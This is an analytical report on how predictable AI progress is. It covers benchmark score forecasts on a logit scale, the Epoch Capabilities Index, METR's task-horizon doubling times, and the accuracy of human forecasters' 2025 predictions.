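The tasks in a test vary in difficulty. A weak model fails almost all of them and a strong one passes almost all of them, so extra capability raises the score most when a model is about halfway. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write this as

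score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is the S-shaped function from METR's task-horizon formula, C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is larger when the tasks are similar in difficulty. The score is 50% when C equals D. If capability grows at a steady rate, the score follows an S-curve over time.

The logit transform turns this curve into α(C − D), which rises in a straight line if C does. A forecaster can extend that line and convert the result back to a score, which always lies between 0% and 100%. But the same error in logits becomes a much larger error in percentage points when the score is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%.

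| Forecast score | Range if the forecast is off by one logit |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% to 5% |
| 10% | 4% to 23% |
| 50% | 27% to 73% |
| 80% | 60% to 92% |
| 95% | 87% to 98% |

Benchmark scores are hardest to predict in the middle of the curve, but the same isn't true of the date when a benchmark will reach a given score. If a score rises by four logits a year, an error of one logit makes the predicted date three months early or late, whether the score is 50% or 95%.

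Gains in percentage points are also hard to compare. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that frontier models gained 30 points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. A 30-point gain from 35% to 65% is 1.2 logits, but one from 65% to 95% is 2.3.

Scores on real tests rarely range from 0% to 100%. Random guessing scores 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100%, as Ho and colleagues point out. The ceiling matters most for high scores. If 5% of a test's questions have wrong answer keys, a score of 92% is 3.4 logits above the midpoint, compared with 2.4 if the ceiling is assumed to be 100%.

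Once a test is nearly saturated, its score is easy to forecast but is a poor measure of further progress. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level maths problems. A forecast of "no change" will now be within two points, however much better at maths later models are.

### Dating the start of the climb

When scores are near zero, their level is also easy to forecast, but the date when they will start to rise noticeably is very uncertain. Suppose a model fails all 100 tasks in a test. Its true success rate could be 0.1% or as high as 3%. These rates are 3.4 logits apart, so if performance improves by four logits a year, that date is uncertain by about ten months, even if the forecaster knows the speed of improvement.

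The speed is usually unknown too. Ho and colleagues warn that their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest tests, because most of the available scores lie on the flat bottom of the curve. Forecasts for these tests would then place the climb later than it actually happens.

A test becomes easier to forecast after it has a few scores well above zero, but the forecasts can still be imprecise. Suppose models score 10% on a set of 100 tasks and 30% six months later. Extending a straight line through the log-odds of those scores gives a forecast of 62% after another six months. Even with independent errors and perfectly steady progress, sampling noise alone gives that forecast a 95% interval of about 36% to 83%.

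### Predicting scores from compute

Where score histories are short, several researchers have tried to predict scores from something with a longer record. David Owen (*How predictable is language model benchmark performance?*, 2024) used training compute to predict results on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. He could predict the total score but not the scores on individual tasks. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) found that a single combination of test scores, which they interpreted as general capability, explained about 80% of the variation between models. However, their method requires some test results from a new family of models to predict the rest.

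In 2023, Ege Erdil and Jaime Sevilla studied how often breakthroughs occur. The question soon became important because reasoning models raised scores faster than the earlier trends.

Later work has used compute to predict scores over short periods, with some success. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated how well the best models at each level of compute perform after post-training. They fitted an S-curve to the 98th percentile of scores from one period and checked it on models from the next, usually about three months later. If the curve still held, 2% of the new models would score above it.

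On four of the six tests, the actual share was within two percentage points of that. The main exception was a set of hard maths problems, where too many newer models scored above the curve in the earliest comparison. Developers were getting better maths results from the same amount of compute.

Percentile forecasts that used compute had an average penalty 21% lower than a constant forecast that ignored it. The S-curve was only about 1% better than a simple step function. Zhang and colleagues tested the curves only at levels of compute that appeared in both periods, so the results don't show whether the curves can predict the scores of larger models.

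### Six methods and one forecast for 2026

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods. Two of them predict a score directly from training compute or release date, using an S-curve. The other four first use a straight line to predict general capability, then an S-curve to convert capability into a score. They measure capability in one of two ways:

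- PC-1 is the combination of test scores that best separates the models, as in the work of Ruan and colleagues.
- Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one.

The backtest used 38 models and six tests. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups and forecast each group's scores from those of all the earlier groups. The table gives the typical error for frontier models in percentage points.

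| Intermediate step | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Predicting PC-1 from release date, and then benchmark scores from PC-1, worked best. For frontier models, release date tracks both growth in compute and improvements in algorithms, even though it contains no technical information about a model. The ranking is uncertain because there were few frontier models and some test periods lasted only two months. The comparison also lacks a "no change" baseline, so it doesn't show how much more accurate any method was than assuming scores would stay the same, if at all.

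For their real forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues chose the second-best method, release date through Elo, because nearly all public frontier models have an Elo rating. In early 2025 they forecast scores for January 2026 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The forecast scores depended on *elicitation*, the effort put into tools, prompts and extra computation to get the best performance from a model. Their abstract gives 54% with a simple agent and 87% with the best available agent, while their introduction gives 55% and 85%.

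The best result at the end of 2025 was about 81%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5. The closest equivalent to a simple agent is probably mini-SWE-agent, a minimal program from the test's developers, which scored about 74% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

| Agent | Known score in early 2025 | Forecast | Outcome | Error in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 33% | 54% | 74% | 0.9 too low |
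| Best available | 62% | 87% | 81% | 0.5 too high |

Both forecasts beat a "no change" baseline at a lead of about ten months. The high-elicitation forecast missed by 6 points, compared with 19 for the baseline, and the low-elicitation forecast missed by 20, compared with 41. The method did worst on the gap between the two agents, which it predicted would be 33 points. The actual gap was about 7 because newer models needed much less help. Part of the miss may come from reasoning models. The low-elicitation forecast left them out, and Pimpale and colleagues named them as a reason their forecasts could be too low.

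They also forecast dates, with much wider intervals for some tests than for others. They expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. For RE-Bench, which tests AI research engineering, the interval for matching human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033. Only eight frontier models had RE-Bench scores, so the data barely constrained the slope.

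### The same models on newer questions

A score can also go out of date without any new model. In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) tested 19 open models on 12 sets of dated questions from sources such as news articles, patents and medical papers. They used each model's scores on older questions to predict its score on the next year's or month's questions.

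Using the latest score to predict future scores was more accurate than using the average of all past scores. It reduced the average absolute error by about a third for yearly predictions and a fifth for monthly ones. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test with regularly updated problems, the reduction was 45%. Time-series methods were even more accurate on the monthly data.

Thomas and colleagues also measured how quickly a score loses its predictive value. On LiveCodeBench, predicting next month's result from a 12-month-old score gave more than twice the error of using last month's score. Using older scores is the same as testing a "no change" forecast at longer lead times, and on most of the benchmarks the error grew smoothly with lead time.

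Because the models stayed fixed, these results measure changes in the questions, not AI progress. They support using the latest score rather than a historical average as a baseline. For choosing between models, however, the latest monthly score was no better than the average, since many of the errors affected all models alike. The results also suggest caution when comparing a new model's score on fresh questions with an old model's score on old ones.

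### Two fast rises

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of game-like puzzles whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and frontier models scored under 1%. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz.

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, when the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

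The first score rose by at least 5.9 logits in eight months, and the second by 3.3 in about a year. The early scores on both tests were too close to zero to give a reliable slope, so a forecaster would have had to use one from other tests. Epoch AI's range of one to three years until saturation is a reasonable choice. In the table, each test's score is assumed to rise linearly in logits and reach 90% after one, two or three years.

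| Test and lead | Starting score | If it takes 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, 8 months | 1% | 48% | 9% | 4% | 79% |
| Remote Labor Index, 1 year | 2.5% | 90% | 32% | 15% | 41% |

For the Remote Labor Index, the range includes the outcome but is too wide for most purposes. For ARC-AGI-3, even the fastest case is far too low. Using the pace of progress on its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, would not have given a better forecast. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, or about 4.4 logits a year. Even a forecaster who had known that pace in March would have predicted about 16% for ARC-AGI-3.

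At best, a method fitted in advance could have given a very wide distribution for ARC-AGI-3 scores, with a real chance of near-saturation within the year. In March, a forecast that scores would still be under 5% would have looked as reasonable as a forecast of near-saturation.

The testing setup adds another source of error. ARC Prize found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted for OpenAI's models. OpenAI had already reported 99.9% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra in September. A forecast of the best ARC-AGI-3 score could therefore be off by 30 points just because it doesn't specify the setup.

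### Are combined indices more predictable?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses the method of Ho and colleagues, who estimated the capability of 179 models and the difficulty of 38 tests from 1,324 scores. The models don't all need scores on the same tests, as long as there is enough overlap. New, harder tests can extend the scale when old ones saturate, so the index doesn't have to follow an S-curve over time.

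Record scores have recently risen at a very steady rate. Epoch AI's data from September 2026 include 13 reasoning models that set a record on release. Their scores are typically about 1.2 points away from a straight line that rises 14 points a year, which puts the models about a month ahead of or behind the trend.

In a simple backtest on the same data, a line through the six record-setting models up to GPT-5, in August 2025, gives 162.0 for 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5, released that day, scored 162.5. A "no change" forecast would have been 12.5 points too low. This is one outcome, and a forecaster in 2025 had different data, but few single tests could be forecast this well ten months ahead.

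Epoch AI's line, fitted to models up to June 2026, also forecast later models well. It gives a score between 165 and 166 for most of September, and Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra, which came out that month, scored 166. The forecast would have looked worse at the end of August. In Epoch AI's data, no model had beaten the June record by mid-August, so by the end of that month the record was 2.5 points below the line, or two months behind.

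For mid-November, the line gives 168, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164.5 to 174. The interval spans about eight months of progress and assumes that the trend doesn't change. The trend did change when reasoning models appeared. The line for non-reasoning models gives 138 for August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. Ho and colleagues found a smaller miss when they extended their own trend from September 2024, so the size of the miss depends on which earlier models the forecaster includes.

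The index can help detect such breaks, but it raises many false alarms. When the rate of progress doubled in simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected the change within two or three months. It also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of simulations where there was none.

A good forecast of the index doesn't guarantee a good forecast of the score on any particular test. Epoch AI fits an S-curve to each test that converts an index value into an expected score, and where the curve is steep, a small error in the index produces a large error in the score. For instance, a version of GPT-5 nano with an index value of 138.8 scored 8% on FrontierMath, and a version of GPT-5 mini at 142.0 scored 19%. The slope between them is about 0.3 logits per index point, which is a rough estimate because it uses only two models. At that slope, if the index forecast is off by up to four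 points, a score forecast at 50% could turn out to be anywhere from 22% to 78%.

### What one number leaves out

Scores on one test predict scores on another poorly. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) used scores on SWE-bench Verified to predict scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, for 34 models. The 95% prediction interval was plus or minus 16 points. Indices that combine tests agree much more closely. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.95 between the ECI and an index built from a different set of tests.

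Averaging explains part of this, because the quirks of individual tests partly cancel out. But a correlation across models of very different strength is almost bound to be high. Both indices also depend on which tests researchers choose to build and developers choose to work on, so they could share a bias.

An overall score loses meaning most clearly when models have different strengths. GPT-6 Astra scores 166 overall, but on Lee's separate indices it scores 170 for maths and 164 for software. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164 overall but 167 for software, so someone choosing a coding model by the overall index would pick the one that is weaker at coding.

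Ho and colleagues found similar patterns in their model's errors. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test that involves images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on that test. The weight of each skill in the index is also partly accidental, because splitting a test into two similar halves and entering both doubles its influence without adding any questions.

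A high index value also doesn't mean that a model can do a given job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. A forecaster interested in one kind of work could instead extend the trend in a narrower index, such as the one for software, but that index would be based on fewer tests and be noisier.

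## The length of software tasks that AI can complete

Unlike a benchmark score, which cannot exceed 100%, a task horizon has no fixed maximum, so its trend could in principle continue for decades. It is also one of the few AI capability trends with a published growth rate old enough to check against later results.

### From timed work to a success curve

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks for the original measurement. Sixty-six take a person 1 to 30 seconds, 97 take one minute to 30 hours, and seven are machine learning research problems rated at eight hours each. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of its successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours.

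Each model then attempts each task about eight times, and a program scores every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits its success curve to these results to find the model's task horizon. The task horizon at 80% success is typically four to six times shorter than at 50%. If the gap is fivefold, the curve's steepness, β, is about 0.86, and a model with a two-hour task horizon would succeed on 80% of 24-minute tasks, 36% of four-hour tasks and 12% of 20-hour tasks.

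The same curve would put the 99% task horizon at about 35 seconds. METR doesn't report that figure, because measuring it would take many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could change the result.

A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed every time on some of them and fail every time on others. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if attempts were independent. Running the same tasks again therefore adds little information, and a more precise estimate of the task horizon requires more tasks.

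Finally, METR gets the doubling time by fitting a straight line to the logarithms of frontier models' task horizons, plotted by release date.

### Three doubling times

METR's headline doubling time has fallen from about 7 months in March 2025 to 4.3 in January 2026 and 3.6 in November 2026. These figures cover different periods and tasks, so the fall may not reflect steady acceleration. The January figures below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and the last row comes from Kinniment and colleagues.

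| Source | Models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 170 tasks | 2019 to 2025 | 207 days | 166 to 240 |
| Kwa and colleagues, 170 tasks | 2024 | 143 days | |
| METR, January 2026, 228 tasks | since 2019 | 196 days | |
| METR, January 2026, 228 tasks | since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 |
| METR, January 2026, 228 tasks | since 2024 | 89 days | |
| Kinniment and colleagues, longer tasks | November 2026 update | about 110 days | |

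In January, the same update gave 6.5, 4.3 or 2.9 months, depending on the start date. November's figure of 3.6 months is between 2.9 and 4.3, so it isn't evidence that growth has sped up since January.

The new tasks also shortened the estimates. The estimate of 131 days since 2023 is within the old suite's interval of 129 to 211, but this is less reassuring than it looks because that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of theirs. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The November suite changed more. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

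The speed-up that METR noted in March 2025 was speculative because it was based on only six models. Suppose six models come out at even intervals over a year, and each task horizon is typically about 35% above or below the trend. Even if the true doubling time is four months, the 95% interval for the estimate runs from 2.7 to 7.7 months, which includes the old trend's doubling time. Analysts had also noticed the faster growth after looking at the data, which makes it more likely that the pattern was due to chance.

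Some later forecasts were too fast and others too slow. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalled reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant eight-hour task horizons by August, but GPT-5 had just reached a little over two hours. He estimated a doubling time of 135 days for 2025, compared with 185 for 2024. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027 as companies ran out of room to expand reinforcement learning quickly. Its chart showed a return to seven-month doublings by the end of 2026, but METR's November estimate shows no sign of that.

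### A backtest from two starting points

METR's first report estimated the task horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at roughly 50 minutes. By November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues had measured task horizons of up to 27 hours. The table projects the 50-minute estimate forward at two doubling times: METR's long-run figure of seven months and the four months it suggested for 2024.

| Dates used | Lead | 7-month trend | 4-month trend |
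|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded | 21 months | 6.7 hours | 32 hours |
| Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet (24 February 2025) to release of Claude Fable 5.2 (9 November 2026) | 623 days | 6.3 hours | 29 hours |
| METR's publication dates (19 March 2025 and 20 November 2026) | 611 days | 6.1 hours | 27 hours |

With release dates, the forecast from the long-run, seven-month trend is too low by a factor of 4.3, and the forecast from the faster trend is within 10% of the outcome. If the record belongs to a model older than Fable 5.2, the lead time is shorter and both forecasts are lower. The near-perfect match obtained using publication dates is partly luck, because the starting estimate had a 95% interval of 28 to 94 minutes. Even from the top of that interval, the seven-month trend reaches only 12 hours.

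The seven-month trend has a skill of 0.83 relative to a "no change" forecast, which would have been too low by a factor of 32. The trend was still not accurate enough for anyone who needed to know whether AI could do a day's work or most of a week's work.

The fast trend predicts less accurately from a later starting point. When Claude Opus 4.5 came out on 24 November 2025, METR put its task horizon at 289 minutes. After 350 days, the seven-month trend gives 15 hours, which is too low by a factor of 1.8, and the four-month trend gives 35 hours, which is too high by a factor of 1.3. The tests from the two starting points share an outcome and half their period, so together they provide little more evidence than one.

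Between these starting points and the 27-hour record, the average doubling time was 4.1 or 4.6 months, longer than the trend's 3.6. A 3.6-month trend that ends at 27 hours would pass through about half an hour in February 2025. The difference may be because the new tasks make older models look weaker, or because growth was uneven. A trend fitted to many models also need not pass through the record.

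Kwa and colleagues also extrapolated that AI would reach a one-month task horizon, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The record of 27 hours would have to double 2.6 more times to get there. Even if growth slowed now to one doubling every seven months, the record would reach one month around June 2028, at the start of their range. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would do so around September 2027.

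### Equally good fits with different futures

All of these forecasts assume the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) tested that assumption on METR's results for the 228-task suite. METR's own method treats all tasks of the same length as equally hard. Moss instead used an item-response model, like those for school exams, which gives each AI an ability and each task a difficulty. In this model, longer tasks are harder on average, but tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty.

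Moss then fitted four curves to ability over time. If ability rises linearly, the task horizon grows exponentially. The quadratic makes that growth accelerate, the power law can make it accelerate or slow, and the saturating curve levels off. All four fitted about equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out results differed by at most about six points, and their predicted probabilities matched actual success rates almost equally well.

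The table gives the average predicted date at which each curve reaches two task lengths at 50% success, with 95% intervals. The longer task length, 125 years, comes from the AI Futures Project's forecast of when AI could automate coding.

| Ability over time | One-month task | 125-year task |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
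| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The linear and quadratic curves differ by 10 months for the shorter task and by 31 months for the longer one. Each interval is calculated as if its curve were correct, so none includes the uncertainty about which curve to use. The intervals are also too narrow because Moss treated the human times as exact.

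Moss's fitted power law bent upwards, so Moss found no support for slower-than-exponential growth among power-law curves. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the estimate of that date hardly moved from the initial assumption, so the data contained almost no information about the date.

METR argues for an exponential because, over the whole period from 2019 to March 2025, it fits much better than either growth by a fixed number of hours per year or a hyperbola that shoots up to infinity. Neither alternative resembles Moss's quadratic, which accelerates gently, so METR's and Moss's findings can both be right. METR also rejects an S-curve, because growth shows no sign of slowing in the data and because small changes in the early part of an S-curve can greatly change its predicted ceiling.

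In a reply to Moss, a METR researcher guessed that only the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit well if the data went back to 2019. Moss refitted the curves to all the available data and found that their scores still differed by only about three points. However, the data from older models added a kink that no single smooth curve fit well. If that kink is a structural break, as the arrival of reasoning models suggests, a smooth accelerating curve could fit the past and still be the wrong basis for a forecast.

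### Why more data may not settle the shape

Adding models released in the same years helps surprisingly little. If *n* models are evenly spread over *T* years with independent errors of size s in the logarithm, the standard error of the quadratic term is about

13.4s / (T²√n).

Doubling the number of models over the same three years reduces this error by only 29%, while a fourth year of releases at the same pace halves the error. More time therefore helps much more than extra models. But the formula assumes that the test stays the same, and METR has had to replace its tasks as models became too capable for them.

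Moss's crossing dates show roughly how slowly the linear and quadratic curves separate. The dates appear to be based on calendar months of about 730 hours, because with METR's working months of 167 hours the linear curve would be well below task horizons that METR had already measured. The dates imply a horizon of about 20 hours for November 2026 on the linear curve and about 40 on the quadratic. METR's 27 hours lies between these values, and both are within a factor-of-2 measurement error of it.

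Changes in the scale are harder to deal with than noise. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. If 100-hour tasks turn out to be only slightly harder for AI than 30-hour ones, steadily improving models will produce an accelerating task horizon, but if they are much harder, the same models will appear to slow down. A forecaster has to predict both how fast models will improve and how much harder longer tasks will be for them.

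### Measurement error and forecast error

A forecast of a task horizon can miss either because progress differed from expectations or because the measurement was inaccurate. The 95% interval for Claude Opus 4.6, the newest model at the time, runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, the model's place on the trend was uncertain by more than 14 months.

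The interval was so wide because the test was close to saturation. To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50%, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. If the model succeeds on nearly all of them, the data give a reasonable lower limit but hardly any upper one. The January suite increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which reduced the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. For Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, the upper limit rose to 5.5 times the estimate. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 long tasks and used estimated times for the rest.

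If measurement errors are independent of progress, the two sources of error add up as variances:

observed error² = true forecast error² + measurement error².

Suppose past forecasts made a given time ahead have a typical error of 0.80 in the natural logarithm, or a factor of 2.2, and measurement error is about 0.64, as the Opus 4.6 interval implies. The true forecast error is then √(0.80² − 0.64²) ≈ 0.48, or a factor of 1.6. Without this correction, progress would look less predictable than it is. Part of the measurement error affects all models alike and cancels out when the starting value and the outcome are measured on the same task suite, but not when the suite changes.

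A forecast of the measured value is subject to errors in both the trend and the measurement. Suppose the true doubling time is between 3.6 and 7 months, and a planner chooses a forecast halfway between the two growth rates. With perfect measurement, the forecast would stay within a factor of 3 for about two years. If measurement can be off by a factor of 2, that leaves only a factor of 1.5 for error in the trend, and the forecast stays within a factor of 3 for about nine months. The nine-month figure assumes the worst case, in which both errors point the same way, but it doesn't account for new shocks and breaks.

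Better measurement is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people complete each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours, more than all the timed work that went into the original suite, and would probably cost more than a million dollars.

The human timings could also bias the results. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for uncertainty in the timings widens the intervals around the task horizons by 14%, and counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Neither changes the growth rate much. But if METR's stronger contractors tended to do the harder tasks, those tasks would look too short relative to the easier ones, which could distort the doubling time. Whether this happened can't be checked with the public data.

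### When ten times longer isn't ten times harder

Even with exact timings, the same proportional increase in the task horizon can represent different amounts of progress. Nguyen and Fithian replaced METR's straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. They found that difficulty for AI barely changes across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

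They checked the new estimates by predicting results on groups of tasks left out of the fitting. Their two models had better average scores than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with task horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the revised horizons fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

Trends that start in 2023 cross this flat region, since METR's latest estimates of the task horizon for the first GPT-4 models are about 3.5 minutes. In this region, a small gain in ability could produce a large jump in the true task horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at around an hour, was already above the region, so it shouldn't affect the backtest much.

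Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's results. Their estimates of each AI's underlying ability, once rescaled, matched METR's task horizons almost exactly, and more closely than their own revised horizons did. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks even where the label in hours is misleading. But they see no reason to expect the same relationship between time and difficulty to hold for tasks longer than the current maximum of about 30 hours, and forecasts about month-long or year-long tasks depend on that relationship holding.

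### Does the trend carry over to real work?

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks overstate the length of tasks that AI can complete in practice. He compares the benchmark trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI internally. For the same models at 80% success, he estimates that benchmark task horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the frontier on 1 September 2026, he calculates a benchmark task horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

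Naam got the 26.7 hours by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into task horizons, not from a METR measurement, and he lists the choice of index among the objections to his argument. In November, METR's longest task horizon was 27 hours at 50% success. If the usual fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% horizons still holds, the 80% horizon is about 5.4 hours. Naam's conversion would then be about five times too high, and the frontier gaps would shrink to roughly 27-fold and 36-fold.

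Much of the remaining gap could come from whose working time is used to measure a task's length. METR's contractors start without knowing a project, as a new hire would. When Kwa and colleagues tested AI on real changes to METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and AI performance matched what the contractors' times would predict. If the companies measure tasks by how long their own experienced staff would take, a difference of this size would reduce a 27-fold gap to between 1.5-fold and 5.4-fold.

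METR's caveats also give reason to expect a large gap. Its tasks are self-contained and come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that a program can't check. METR has found that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that measured performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result. It expects task horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

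A constant gap between METR's time horizons and those for real work matters much less for forecasting than a growing one. If real-work horizons are always 30 times shorter, they double just as quickly and reach any given length about 20 months later, assuming a four-month doubling time. A forecaster can therefore use METR's growth rate and correct only the level.

Some evidence suggests that growth rates are similar across different kinds of tasks. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty and changing conditions, and found that performance had improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner halves. On SWE-bench Verified, the doubling time was shorter, at around 70 days, though the human times were quick estimates. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use,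 and found similar exponential trends, although the length of tasks AI could complete differed greatly between areas and many of these datasets were less reliable.

Other evidence suggests slower growth on tasks whose results are hard to check. The acceleration that Epoch AI found was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where companies can train models against automatic checks. In METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show lower performance, but one round of tests can't show how quickly it is improving. Nguyen and Fithian cite work on a wide range of economic tasks in which the time a task takes people was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed. For such work, a task horizon may not be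 a meaningful measure.

Naam claims that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal task horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. If this continues, it will be a serious problem for anyone using METR's doubling time to forecast automation. But the evidence so far covers only four months, enough for one doubling if the doubling time is four months. A change in the tasks that staff give to AI could hide that much growth, since people tend to assign harder work to better models. Naam acknowledges that some internal tasks may be impossible and that Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data, could be far ahead. A year of results on a fixed set of internal tasks would be a much better test.

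## How far ahead human forecasters have been right

A fitted trend uses only past data, but human forecasters can also consider that a new kind of model is about to come out, or that a recent speed-up may be noise. If this helps much, their forecasts should stay accurate further ahead than those from a fitted trend. The record is best for forecasts one year ahead.

### The 2025 survey

Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a forecasting survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress. Most had found it through social media or the site's newsletter. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, describes the group as fairly junior. Although 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, four fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

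| Quantity | Starting value | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
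| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The starting values include scores from OpenAI's o3, which had just raised the FrontierMath record from 2% to 24%. Some people answered the survey before AI Digest added those scores.

On the four tests scored in percentages, the median forecast had a typical error of 0.65 logits, compared with 1.57 for "no change", so the forecasters' skill was 0.83. Nearly all of their advantage came from OSWorld and Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast was 7 points too high and "no change" was 9 points too low, but "no change" was slightly closer in logits.

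It is fairer to compare the human forecasts with a fitted trend. Pimpale and colleagues' statistical method gave 87% for SWE-bench Verified at about the same time, so it was wrong in the same way as the human forecasters and by almost the same amount. On RE-Bench, the human forecasters did better. Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, cite a paper whose forecast did not reach a score of 1 until 2027, and suspect that its data made the forecast too conservative. The survey's median was almost exactly right, although the outcome comes from a single model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of the seven tasks.

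Some forecasts were also wrong because people relied on extra knowledge. Many respondents expected AI companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. They forecast a top score of 62%, but the best model scored 82%.

The revenue forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9, and about half of that miss, on a logarithmic scale, may come from an outdated starting value. The survey's starting value of $4.7 billion included OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of the year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $22 billion from the correct starting value. Revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

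Respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk ratings for its models. The medians were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The medians' average Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to prove much, but Epoch AI suggests that people did worse on AI's effects in the world partly because they had less good data to extrapolate. If so, judgement was least accurate on questions without a good trend to extend, which is where forecasters most need it.

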